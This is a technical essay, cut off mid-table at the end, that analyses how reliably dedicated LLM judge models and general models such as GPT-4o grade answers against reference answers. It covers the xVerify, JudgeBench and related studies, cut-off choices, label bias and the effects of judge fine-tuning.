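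GPT-4's scores are those of a 2024 model. Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, measured 96.4% for GPT-4o on their own test set in a larger comparison a year later. Extraction seems to have improved as well. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports an accuracy of 98% to 99% for a newer model, based on a check of 100 extractions. In the one clear failure, the response revised part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. The figure is rough, because the task differed from KAF's and a person reviewed only 15 of the 100 cases (the five that a first check had flagged and ten others).

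Some current graders combine the two approaches in one general-purpose model. For the cybersecurity tests in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single call to GPT-5.4 first extracts the stated answer and then grades it. Because seeing the reference answer could bias the extraction, the prompt forbids the model to correct, infer or improve the stated answer as it extracts.

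## Whether the 2025 test treated the judges fairly

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested all five judge families, GPT-4o, rule-based tools and their own xVerify models on two sets of labelled responses. The test set has 6,122 responses to questions from benchmarks that also supplied xVerify's training data, and the generalization set has 6,468 responses to questions from other benchmarks. GPT-4o agreed with the labels about 96% of the time on both sets, and CompassJudger-1-32B about 92%. No other dedicated judge reached 76%, and PandaLM agreed with 13.7% of the labels on the test set.

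Part of this gap comes from how the team ran the judges. It used GPT-4o and CompassJudger to classify each response as correct or incorrect. It used the other four families to score each response, then converted the scores into verdicts by a rule it did not publish.

### What the prompts asked for

Chen and colleagues based their prompts on the judge developers' templates and used similar templates where the originals did not fit the task. Every prompt included the reference answer, but the prompts differed in most other ways.

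| Grader | Requested output | Quality to judge | Marking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Correct" or "Incorrect", in a structured format | Correctness | Four |
| CompassJudger-1 | "Correct" or "Incorrect" | Correctness | The same four |
| JudgeLM, PandaLM | A score from 1 to 10, then an explanation | Accuracy | None |
| Auto-J | A critique, then a rating from 1 to 10 | Not specified | None |
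| Prometheus 2 | Feedback, then a score from 1 to 5 | Logical reasoning | A rubric on reasoning |

The four marking rules cover revised answers, mathematical equivalence, option labels and free-form answers, much as the human annotators' guidelines did. GPT-4o and CompassJudger therefore had most of the marking scheme, while the other judges had no rules for penalising a missing option letter or unusual notation.

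Prometheus had the least suitable instructions. Its rubric gives a 1 for a complete lack of logical reasoning and a 5 for consistently advanced reasoning, and the prompt tells it to judge strictly by that rubric. One question asks what kind of map shows the global distribution of coal, and the full response is "The answer is (III) thematic map." This is correct but contains no reasoning, so a judge that follows the rubric should give it a low score. Such bare answers are probably common, because half of the eight prompt templates that produced the responses did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. A long, orderly derivation with an error in the last line, however, could earn a 4. The prompt also includes a reference answer presented as worth a 5, so correctness could still have some effect on the score. But users can write their own rubric for Prometheus, so the team could have given it one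 about matching the reference.

The team gave JudgeLM and PandaLM the same prompt, which suited neither model well. The team did not use JudgeLM's published method for grading single answers, and PandaLM had been trained only to choose between two answers.

Long responses also put PandaLM and JudgeLM at a disadvantage, but the testers cannot be blamed for this, since anyone using these judges on long reasoning would have the same problem. Both judges were trained on short inputs, whereas the dataset deliberately includes some responses of more than 6,000 characters. Such a response is very roughly 1,500 tokens, which exceeds PandaLM's training limit even without the question and the instructions.

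### How a cut-off changes the verdicts

Suppose a judge scores ten responses, of which the first five are correct:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

This judge is fairly good at telling right from wrong. There are 25 ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one, and it scores the correct one higher in 22 of them. Its measured performance still depends heavily on the cut-off:

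| Cut-off | Accepted responses | Accuracy | F1 | Benchmark score of the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A to G | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| 7 | A, B, C, F | 70% | 67% | 40% |
| 8 | A, B, C | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | A | 60% | 33% | 10% |

The tested model's true score is 50%. The same ten judgments put it anywhere from 10% to 70%.

A single cut-off also treats judges unequally if they use the scale differently. A harsher judge might rank these responses identically but score each three points lower (with a minimum of 1). With a cut-off of 7, it would accept only response A. Auto-J is harsh, since few of the ratings in its training data reached 7. A cut-off that works for JudgeLM could make Auto-J reject nearly everything.

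The usual remedy is to choose each judge's cut-off on a separate set of labelled responses. A few hundred would have been enough, and Chen and colleagues had 43,204 labelled training examples. They may have done this, but the paper doesn't report any judge's cut-off or how they chose it. Neither does the README published with their code, which covers only how to run xVerify.

The team did not disclose the cut-offs it used to turn scores into verdicts, so the test cannot show that such verdicts are unreliable, as the team claims. Low accuracy could mean either that the judge cannot separate correct responses from wrong ones or that the cut-off was badly placed.

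### PandaLM and unreadable output

Judges sometimes write something that a program cannot turn into a verdict, such as an empty reply or a critique with no score. A tester can drop these cases, count them as "incorrect" verdicts or count them as errors. Neither the paper nor the README states which rule the team used.

The published scores suggest that the test did not treat unsupported question types the same way for every tool. Two of the rule-based tools, OpenCompass and DeepSeek Math Verify, handle only multiple-choice and maths questions. OpenCompass's overall accuracy of 79.64% on the test set is its accuracy on those two types alone. DeepSeek Math Verify's overall accuracy of 52.52% can be reproduced only by counting all 2,128 short-answer and classification responses as errors. If it had been scored the same way as OpenCompass, its accuracy would have been 80.5%.

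PandaLM's 13.7% accuracy makes most sense if the team counted unreadable output as errors. A coin flip would agree with the labels about half the time, whatever the mix of correct and wrong responses. If PandaLM had given a real verdict on every response, reversing them all would give 86.3% accuracy, higher than every dedicated judge in the test except CompassJudger-1-32B. PandaLM is unlikely to have distinguished correct from wrong responses that well while consistently reporting the opposite.

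Unreadable replies cannot have counted as "incorrect" verdicts either. Roughly half of the test-set responses are wrong, so a judge whose replies were mostly unreadable would then have scored close to 50%. If unreadable replies counted as errors by the judge, and PandaLM's readable verdicts were about as accurate as the 51.9% it scored in the 2024 test, then only about a quarter of its replies were readable. The program may also have misread some replies. For instance, PandaLM usually names the better answer with a "1" or a "2", which the program may have treated as a score.

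Running times suggest the same. PandaLM-7B took 76 seconds to judge 200 maths responses, while JudgeLM-7B, which is the same size and had the same prompt, took 469. PandaLM was evidently writing very little, although the prompt included an instruction to explain the score after giving it. It might have given only scores, but that alone would not explain such low accuracy.

JudgeLM's results are also suspiciously low. Its three sizes scored between 45.9% and 65.8% on the test set, compared with 75.6% to 78.7% in 2024, when Yu and colleagues simply asked it for "correct" or "incorrect". The 2025 responses include long output from reasoning models and were probably harder to grade, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

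### Comparison with a constant grader

The paper does not report what share of the responses is correct, which one needs in order to interpret accuracy. The share can be worked out approximately from the published scores. Let TP be the correct responses that a grader accepts, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects, each as a share of all responses. F1 is then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

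FP and FN together make up all the errors, so they add up to 1 − accuracy. Substituting this and solving for TP gives

TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Two graders' scores are enough to bound the share for the maths responses in the generalization set:

1. xVerify-32B-I has an F1 of 90.09% and an accuracy of 95.59%. Its TP is 0.9009 × 0.0441 / (2 × 0.0991), or 20.0%. At least 20.0% of the responses must therefore be correct.
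2. DeepSeek Math Verify has an F1 of 11.69% and an accuracy of 79.83%, so its TP is only 1.3%. The rest of its right verdicts, 78.5% of all responses, are rejections of wrong responses. At most 21.5% can therefore be correct.

An estimated 391 to 419 of the set's 1,948 maths responses are correct. This range is inferred from rounded scores and is not a published figure. It assumes that both graders' scores cover all 1,948 responses and use the same labels, that "correct" is the positive class, and that any missing verdicts count as errors in both accuracy and F1. Anyone can check the estimate by counting the labels in the dataset, which Chen and colleagues have put on Hugging Face.

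A constant grader that always says "incorrect" would therefore score between 78.5% and 79.9% on these responses. The same formula, under the same assumptions, shows what kinds of right verdicts each real grader gave:

| Grader | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted, of 391 to 419 | Wrong responses rejected, of 1,529 to 1,557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.76% | 371 | 1,475 |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 84.91% | 379 | 1,275 |
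| Constant "incorrect" | 78.5% to 79.9% | 0 | All |
| Auto-J-13B | 76.54% | 25 | 1,466 |
| Prometheus 2, 8×7B | 60.27% | 379 | 795 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 44.87% | 148 | 726 |
| PandaLM-7B | 15.97% | 90 | 221 |

CompassJudger-1-32B is the only dedicated judge that beats the constant grader here. The smaller or larger versions missing from the table don't change that. Auto-J comes close only because it behaves almost like a constant grader, accepting about one in sixteen correct responses.

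Prometheus made the opposite kind of error. It accepted as many correct responses as CompassJudger-1-32B but rejected only about half of the wrong ones. A cut-off that was too high for Auto-J and too low for Prometheus would explain both results. The reasoning rubric could also explain Prometheus's result, since a wrong solution can be well argued. The judges' raw scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

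These maths responses all answer questions from one hard benchmark, LiveMathBench. The tested models got most of the questions wrong, so a grader that always answers "incorrect" does well. On the test set's maths problems, the same method gives an estimate of 42% to 46% correct responses, so that grader would score at most 58%. Auto-J-13B, Prometheus 2 and JudgeLM-13B all scored higher, so they were getting some information from the responses, even with unsuitable prompts.

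### GPT-4o's part in the labels

The test might also have favoured GPT-4o, which helped to label the data. Before any person saw the responses, GPT-4o labelled each one twice, using two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. One of these prompts is almost identical to the one the team later used when it also tested GPT-4o as a grader with chain of thought. If the team had kept GPT-4o's labels, the test would have measured little more than how often GPT-4o agreed with itself.

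People also labelled every response in both sets, which removes most of this concern. The team employed eight annotators, two of whom reviewed difficult cases and settled disagreements. According to the paper, annotators saw the question, the response, the correct answer and the range of possible answers. GPT-4o's verdict is not on that list, so it probably did not influence them. The paper does not explain how the team resolved disagreements between GPT-4o and the annotators.

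The final labels also differ from GPT-4o's own verdicts. With chain of thought, the setting closest to the labelling procedure, GPT-4o disagreed with 3.1% of the labels in the test set and 4.1% in the generalization set. On the generalization-set maths problems, GPT-4o gave 192 more correct verdicts than CompassJudger-1-32B. Correcting a label that wrongly favoured GPT-4o over CompassJudger would take one correct verdict from GPT-4o and give one to CompassJudger, so label bias could account for the whole lead only if 96 labels, about one in twenty, were wrong in this way.

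GPT-4o also enlarged the maths data by rewriting answers in equivalent forms, such as 2.7 × 10³ for 2700. If it made a mistake in a rewrite, it might repeat that mistake when grading. The paper describes the rewriting after the human labelling and does not make clear whether annotators also checked the rewritten answers.

GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models whose responses the graders marked, and a model may grade its own responses leniently. GPT-4o wrote only 400 responses in the test set and 305 in the generalization set. Even if it graded all of them correctly, leaving them out would lower its accuracy by no more than a quarter of a point. CompassJudger, which is built on Qwen2.5, could have favoured related models more often, since Qwen models and their derivatives wrote nearly half of the test-set responses.

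### CompassJudger against GPT-4o

The comparison between CompassJudger-1 and GPT-4o is the fairest in the test. Both received the reference answer and the same four rules, and both had to reply with a verdict, so no cut-off was needed. The main difference was that GPT-4o had to put its verdict in a structured format.

Under these conditions, CompassJudger-1-32B came close to GPT-4o on multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, with accuracy ranging from about three points below GPT-4o's to slightly above it. Across both sets, GPT-4o gave 556 more correct verdicts, and maths, the fourth question type, accounted for 460 of that difference.

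On maths, CompassJudger-1-32B recognised correct answers about as well as GPT-4o but accepted far more wrong ones. In the generalization set, it accepted eight more correct responses than GPT-4o and rejected 200 fewer wrong ones. In the test set, it accepted 18 fewer correct responses and rejected 250 fewer wrong ones. This leniency would raise the scores of the models under test and would be a more serious fault in a grader used for training.

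The smaller CompassJudgers did much worse with the same prompt. The 14B version scored only about 51% on both sets, below the 7B version's 66% to 67%, although it had done very well at comparing reasoned answers on RewardBench. On the test set, it accepted most correct responses but rejected fewer than one in five wrong ones. It may have been extremely lenient, or the program may have failed to read its output. It took an average of 333 seconds to judge 200 responses, while an xVerify model of the same size took 71 with the same prompt. So it was probably writing much more than the single word requested, and a program could easily misread the extra text.

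The result for the 32B version shows that a dedicated judge with suitable instructions can grade most kinds of objective answer nearly as well as GPT-4o. It doesn't show that judge training caused the weakness in maths. GPT-4o is a different model of undisclosed size, and Chen and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-32B, the general model behind CompassJudger-1-32B, with the same prompt.

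## What judge training adds and what it takes away

A dedicated judge might grade objective answers badly because its base model was too weak for the job, or because fine-tuning on one kind of judgment narrowed a capable base model until it could no longer follow other instructions. In the first case, the same training should turn a stronger model into a good grader, but in the second it would damage the stronger model too.

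The cleanest way to measure the effect of judge training is to give a judge and its untuned base model the same items and prompt. Most studies instead compare judges with GPT-4, which differs from them in size and age as well as training.

### Judges on one another's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues made the broadest case that judge training narrows what a model can do, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (first posted in March 2024 and later revised). They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested rule-based graders on maths. Huang, Qu and colleagues ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on all four developers' tests, changing the prompts as little as possible.

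| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

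The first three tests ask for a choice between two answers, and the fourth asks for a score. Each judge beat GPT-3.5 on its own test, and Prometheus also beat GPT-4. The judges did badly in the format they were not trained on. JudgeLM and PandaLM, trained on pairs, gave scores that correlated only weakly with the labels. Prometheus, trained on scores, picked the better answer in only a quarter of the pairs in JudgeLM's test.

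Much of Prometheus's failure came from the format, which required it to choose between two answers. When it scored each answer separately and the two scores were compared, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Evidently it could tell to some extent which answer was better, but could not output that judgment as a choice.

Auto-J is the exception, and I think its row is the most informative in the table. It was trained on both comparisons and single ratings, and it beat GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests and nearly matched it on the fourth test. It also beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. So judge training doesn't have to limit a model to one format. The models that failed in one format were those trained only on the other.

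On MT-Bench, which requires assessing multi-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. All four had been trained on single turns.

### Good-looking wrong answers

A judge can do well on its own test by relying on surface features that usually accompany good answers, such as fluency and length. The LLMBar benchmark is designed to expose this. Four of its five sets are adversarial, pairing an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks better but doesn't.

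On the adversarial sets, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random, so they often preferred the wrong answer because it looked better. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6% on the same sets. On the ordinary set, the judges scored between 53% and 70%, and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

This habit is worrying in a grader, since a long, confident derivation can end in a wrong number. But LLMBar tests whether an answer follows an instruction, and the habit might do less harm when a grader can check against a reference answer. The result also does not show that judge training created the habit, because the team did not run the untuned base models. Huang and colleagues suspect that learning to write fluent, wordy text makes a model favor it. They also trained a judge from DeBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text rather than writing it, and it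 did better than the four judges on every adversarial set.

### Factuality, with a fitted cut-off

The experiment closest to objective grading used HaluEval, whose three parts test whether a judge can recognise factual errors in summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. Auto-J and Prometheus scored each item, and the team searched for the cut-off that best turned those scores into verdicts. This search addresses one of the main objections to the 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, who did not report their cut-offs.

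| Judge | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Even with a fitted cut-off, the judges evidently still lagged behind the general-purpose models, although Auto-J matched GPT-3.5 on question answering. The best cut-off should give at least 50% accuracy, because an extreme one makes a judge grade every answer the same way, and either "correct" or "incorrect" must be right at least half the time. Prometheus scored below 50% on two parts, so its cut-off can't simply have been chosen to maximise accuracy on these items. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

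The judges also trailed the GPT models on harmful content. On ToxicChat, which tests for toxicity, Auto-J scored 87.4% and Prometheus 77.1%, compared with about 95% for both GPT models. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two responses, PandaLM scored 57.0%, JudgeLM 82.5%, Auto-J 86.9% and GPT-4 98.8%.

### What happens when the prompt changes

A judge that no longer responds to its prompt can't be redirected to a new task, such as grading objective answers. Huang and colleagues tested this in three ways.

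First, they replaced the prompts that named a specific quality, such as factuality, with each judge's original general prompt. On HaluEval, the general prompt raised accuracy slightly, by less than three points. They concluded that Auto-J and Prometheus had lost the ability to understand instructions. But in their own SALAD-Bench results, Auto-J scored 86.9% with the safety prompt and 71.8% without it, so it must have been using some of the instruction.

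Second, they asked for reasoning before the verdict. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 points on PandaLM's. JudgeLM and PandaLM still wrote the verdict first, as they had in training. This is the study's firmest evidence of narrowing, because it concerns what the models wrote rather than how well they judged. Zhu and colleagues had got JudgeLM to explain first only by training it to do so.

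Third, they put a few worked examples in the prompt. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's test, while PandaLM's accuracy hardly changed. According to the paper, both techniques greatly improve the closed models, but its results for examples are mixed. GPT-4 dropped from 75.8% to 64.9% on PandaLM's test, and GPT-3.5 improved on one test and got worse on the other. Examples can therefore make general-purpose models less accurate too.

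Cao and colleagues found the same rigidity in newer judges while testing CompassJudger-1. Half of their JudgerBench test uses the prompt templates of four existing benchmarks, and they could not report scores for the many judge models that failed to follow the templates. In one prompt, a user has asked for a 12-bar chord progression in the Lydian mode. The judge must write its own progression, compare both assistants' answers with it, correct their mistakes, and finish with one of five labels ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". GPT-4o wrote its own progression and then assessed the two answers, as required.

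A high score for comparing answers did not guarantee good results on other tests. Skywork, a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.0% on RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4o's 86.7%, but has no score on the template half of JudgerBench. Self-taught, a 70B judge, scored 90.0% on RewardBench but only 44.3% on English human votes, where Qwen2.5-7B, a general model a tenth of its size, scored 56.7%.

Cao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the uniform formats of the judges' training data. Adding ordinary instructions to their own training mix raised the 7B judge's average on four general benchmarks from 49.0 to 52.8 and its judging score slightly, from 69.3 to 69.7. This suggests that the narrowing depends on the mix and that developers can avoid at least some of it.

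### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model as a judge turns it into a classifier for one task, a system that can only map each input to one of a few labels. This claim was in the subtitle of an earlier version of their paper.

To support the claim, they trained three new judges on each of the four families' data:

- Vicuna-7B, trained to write its judgment as text in the usual way.
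- Vicuna-7B with its text output replaced by a layer that returns only a label or a score.
- DeBERTa, about a twentieth of Vicuna's size, also returning only a label or a score.

If judging drew on the model's ability to use language, the first version should have won, but the three versions scored about the same on two of the tests. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and their correlations with the labels on Prometheus's test were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.84. The exception was Auto-J's test, where DeBERTa scored 31.7% and the two Vicuna versions about 47%. The team thinks DeBERTa's 512-token limit cut off many of those inputs.

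On Prometheus's test, the three also correlated much more strongly with one another (above 0.95) than with GPT-4 (about 0.63).

These results show that a small classifier can pass the judges' own tests, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence of general judgment. The results leave open whether the language model lost anything in training, because a classifier and a judge trained on the same data will give similar answers whether or not the judge has lost other abilities. Demonstrating a loss would require measuring Vicuna's abilities before and after training, and the paper has no results for untuned Vicuna.

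The claim is also too strong if taken literally. A pure classifier of answer pairs could not label a single answer "correct" or "incorrect", but JudgeLM did so in the 2024 test by Yu and colleagues and was right more than three-quarters of the time. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that judges become less reliable the further a task is from their training.

A method in the same paper gives this weaker version some support. To estimate how much of a judge's certainty came from judge training, the team measured how certain the judge was of each word it wrote and subtracted the same measure for its base model. Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench closely followed this estimate. When the team passed the less certain half of the items to GPT-4, JudgeLM's accuracy on SALAD-Bench rose from 82.8% to 96.4%. A judge can therefore be useful for the items it grades reliably, provided that another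 grader handles the rest.

### Small general models on the same answers

The case that base models are weak graders rests mainly on a short appendix to the December 2025 version of the xVerify paper. To measure how much their training had contributed, Chen and colleagues tested four general models, without fine-tuning, on their two sets of labelled responses.

| Untuned model | Released | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, generalization set |
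|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | September 2024 | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | June 2024 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | September 2024 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | September 2024 | 54.0% | 56.1% |

Llama-3.2-3B, with no training as a judge, beat every dedicated judge except CompassJudger-1-32B on both sets. It has less than half the parameters of the smallest PandaLM, JudgeLM or Prometheus. So a model far less capable than GPT-4 can outdo most dedicated judges on this material.

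The comparison is not entirely fair to the judges, because the untuned models had xVerify's prompt, with the four marking rules, while most of the judges had to give scores. Prometheus 2, the best of the judges that gave scores, trailed Llama-3.2-3B by about ten points. Better instructions might have closed some of that gap.

CompassJudger got the same prompt, so it is a better comparison. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored slightly above CompassJudger-1-7B on both sets and more than 15 points above the 14B version. All three belong to the Qwen2.5 family and the general model is by far the smallest, so weak base models can't explain the result. Either judge training made the middle-sized models worse at this task, or the program misread their replies, which the 14B version's long running time suggests. Either would be a drawback of the training, but misread replies would be much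 easier to fix.

Small general models also have limits. Llama-3.2-1B scored barely higher than a grader that always says "incorrect" would. Such a grader would score between 50% and 53% on the test set, based on the method used earlier to estimate the share of correct responses. Gemma-2-9B did worse than a model a third of its size. By the same method, at least three-quarters of its errors were wrong responses that it marked correct, a fault CompassJudger-1-32B also showed in maths.

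### Does CompassJudger-1-32B owe its score to its base model?

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues argued that CompassJudger-1-32B did well because of its base model, not its judge training. They pointed out that only the 32B version scored above 90%, while the smaller ones stayed below 80%, and that their own smallest verifier, with half a billion parameters, beat the 32B judge. The claim no longer appears in the discussion of results in the December 2025 version.

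The first reason is partly convincing. All the CompassJudger-1 models went through much the same training, so the differences between them should come mainly from their base models. But if the base model alone determined the scores, they should rise steadily with size, and the 14B version did worse than the 7B. Even a steady rise would show only that the base model matters, not that the training added nothing.

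I think the second reason suggests the opposite. If a tiny model can outperform a 32B judge after training on the right task, then training can matter more than the base model. This supports the claim that CompassJudger had the wrong training for this job.

Running the untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same responses would largely settle whether judge training helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues had access to the model, since they built their largest verifier on it. A score of about 92% would mean that the training had changed little, 96% that it had done harm, and 85% that it had helped.

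### Judges beside their untuned relatives

No study I know of has compared any of the five judge families with its own base model at grading objective answers against a reference. Several studies make similar comparisons, and most of their results favour judge training.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, came closest on the task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 11 language models, including JudgeLM-7B, graded the answers. Every grader received the reference answers and the same instruction to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The team measured agreement with people by Scott's π:

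π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often the two accept answers overall. Chance-level agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. People scored 0.96 against the majority verdict of three human graders.

| Grader | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 |
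| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.26 |

On these questions, a π of 0.65 corresponds to roughly 87% accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo's π of 0.87 corresponds to about 95%. A rule that accepts any response containing a reference answer scored 0.64, and JudgeLM did no better.

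The test did not include Vicuna, JudgeLM's base model. The closest comparison is with Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size from the same line, and JudgeLM graded clearly better. Llama-2-7B was also much more lenient, accepting 85% of the answers, while JudgeLM accepted 75% and people accepted 70%. If Vicuna grades similarly to Llama-2-7B, judge training improved its grading, even on a task and in a format that the training did not cover. The choice of general model made a larger difference, with scores ranging from 0.26 to 0.88.

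When Thakur and colleagues added detailed guidelines to the instructions, only the three best graders benefited, and the others agreed with people less. Most of those others were general models, so some of the trouble judge models have with complicated prompts may come from their small size rather than from judge training.

A second study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), compares each of six fine-tuned judges with its correct base model, but uses a different measure. For each of 650 questions, a judge sees six answers from a single strong model, two at a time and in both orders. The study counts how often the verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places. This happened in 76.5% of pairs for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 59.2% for the Prometheus 2 judge built on it. Training also lowered the rate for four of the other five judges, but raised it for JudgeLRM-3B,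 from 68.7% to 75.7%.

More consistent judges also seem to be more accurate. Across 13 general models, those with more inconsistent verdicts made more errors on questions with known preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the consistency test perfectly.

Cao and colleagues provide a third comparison, between CompassJudger-1-7B and the general chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge scored 83.1% on RewardBench and 89.5% on its reasoning questions, compared with 78.9% and 79.7% for the chat model. On the half of JudgerBench that uses set templates, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o was 68.7%, compared with 59.0% for the chat model. The training therefore made the model better at comparing reasoned answers. But on the xVerify responses, the judge did worse than a general Qwen2.5 model with half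 a billion parameters. In this model at least, skill at picking the better of two answers apparently carried over poorly to checking one answer against a reference.

### Context length

PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained on much shorter inputs than the general models can take. Of the four untuned models that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B accepts about 8,000 tokens and the other three accept 128,000. Some responses in that test exceed PandaLM's training limit, so length probably accounts for some of its errors.

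Nobody has measured how many of these errors are due to response length. The paper doesn't report each judge's accuracy by length, which would be the obvious check. JudgeLM did much better on classification than on maths, as one would expect if length were the problem, but maths answers are also harder to compare, so the difference is weak evidence.

Two results suggest that length is not the main cause. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, JudgeLM was far behind GPT-4 Turbo even though most of the trivia answers were only a few words long. The verifier that Chen and colleagues built on Gemma-2-9B, which has a context limit of 8,000 tokens, did about as well as those built on models with 16 times the context, so the shorter limit was evidently enough for their responses.

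### Age

Most of the judges in these comparisons started from models released in 2023, and general models have improved quickly since. Llama-3.2-3B's 85% is good evidence that a small model from late 2024 can grade these answers, but weaker evidence that the older base models could not, because Chen and colleagues did not test any of those models untuned.

In the trivia results, Llama-2-13B, the chat model on which Li and colleagues built Auto-J, scored 0.74, ahead of the newer Llama-3-8B and close to Llama-3.1-8B. A base model from 2023 could therefore grade short factual answers fairly well. A base model's age may matter more when it grades long maths responses, but this is a conjecture.

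A judge's training data also becomes outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style maths problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They sorted the models that wrote the responses into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

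On the maths problems, every judge trained on the older models' responses did worse on the newer models' responses. Part of the drop came from outdated training data, since retraining the judges on the newer responses consistently improved their results. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on newer responses handled older ones much better. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

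Singh and colleagues studied pairwise judges that worked without a reference answer, and having one would probably soften the effect. Still, PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained on answers from 2023 models and then graded the output of reasoning models, a larger change than the one those judges faced.

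## Judging correctness without a reference answer

In the 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with about 96% of the human labels with the reference answer in its prompt. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges without a reference. Each judge saw two responses to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and had to choose the better one. GPT-4o chose correctly in 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt and in 56.6% with a more elaborate one.

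The best models of 2026 score above 90% on the same pairs, so judges can do better than GPT-4o did. Still, GPT-4o's result suggests that its success as a grader depended heavily on being given the reference answer.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

The questions come from existing benchmarks whose answers a program can check. The knowledge questions are college-level exam items from MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options each. The reasoning and maths questions include logic puzzles and competition problems, and the coding questions come from programming contests.

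Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They kept a question only if it received both correct and incorrect responses, then paired one of each. Of 1,400 knowledge questions, 347 met this condition. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

The same model wrote both responses, so their style offers little evidence of which is correct. Correct responses average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so favouring longer answers does not help a judge.

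The drawback is that GPT-4o has to judge questions it is known to answer erratically. To measure this bias, the team built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly below its score on its own pairs, so the choice of questions can't fully explain its poor result.

### What counts as guessing

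Each judge compares every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Reversing the verdict when the order changes counts as wrong, and so do two ties.

Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing. That is correct for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the two responses are swapped. A judge that guesses again after the swap would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response would score 0.

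The meaning of GPT-4o's 50.9% therefore depends on how it guessed. If its guesses were consistent, it could hardly tell the responses apart. If they were independent, it recognised the correct response in a share x of the pairs and got a quarter of the rest by luck, so x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.509 and x is about 35%. Even under this more favourable assumption, it was guessing on about 65% of the pairs.

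### The dedicated judges

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly, of 350 | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Ties and unreadable verdicts, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 56.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
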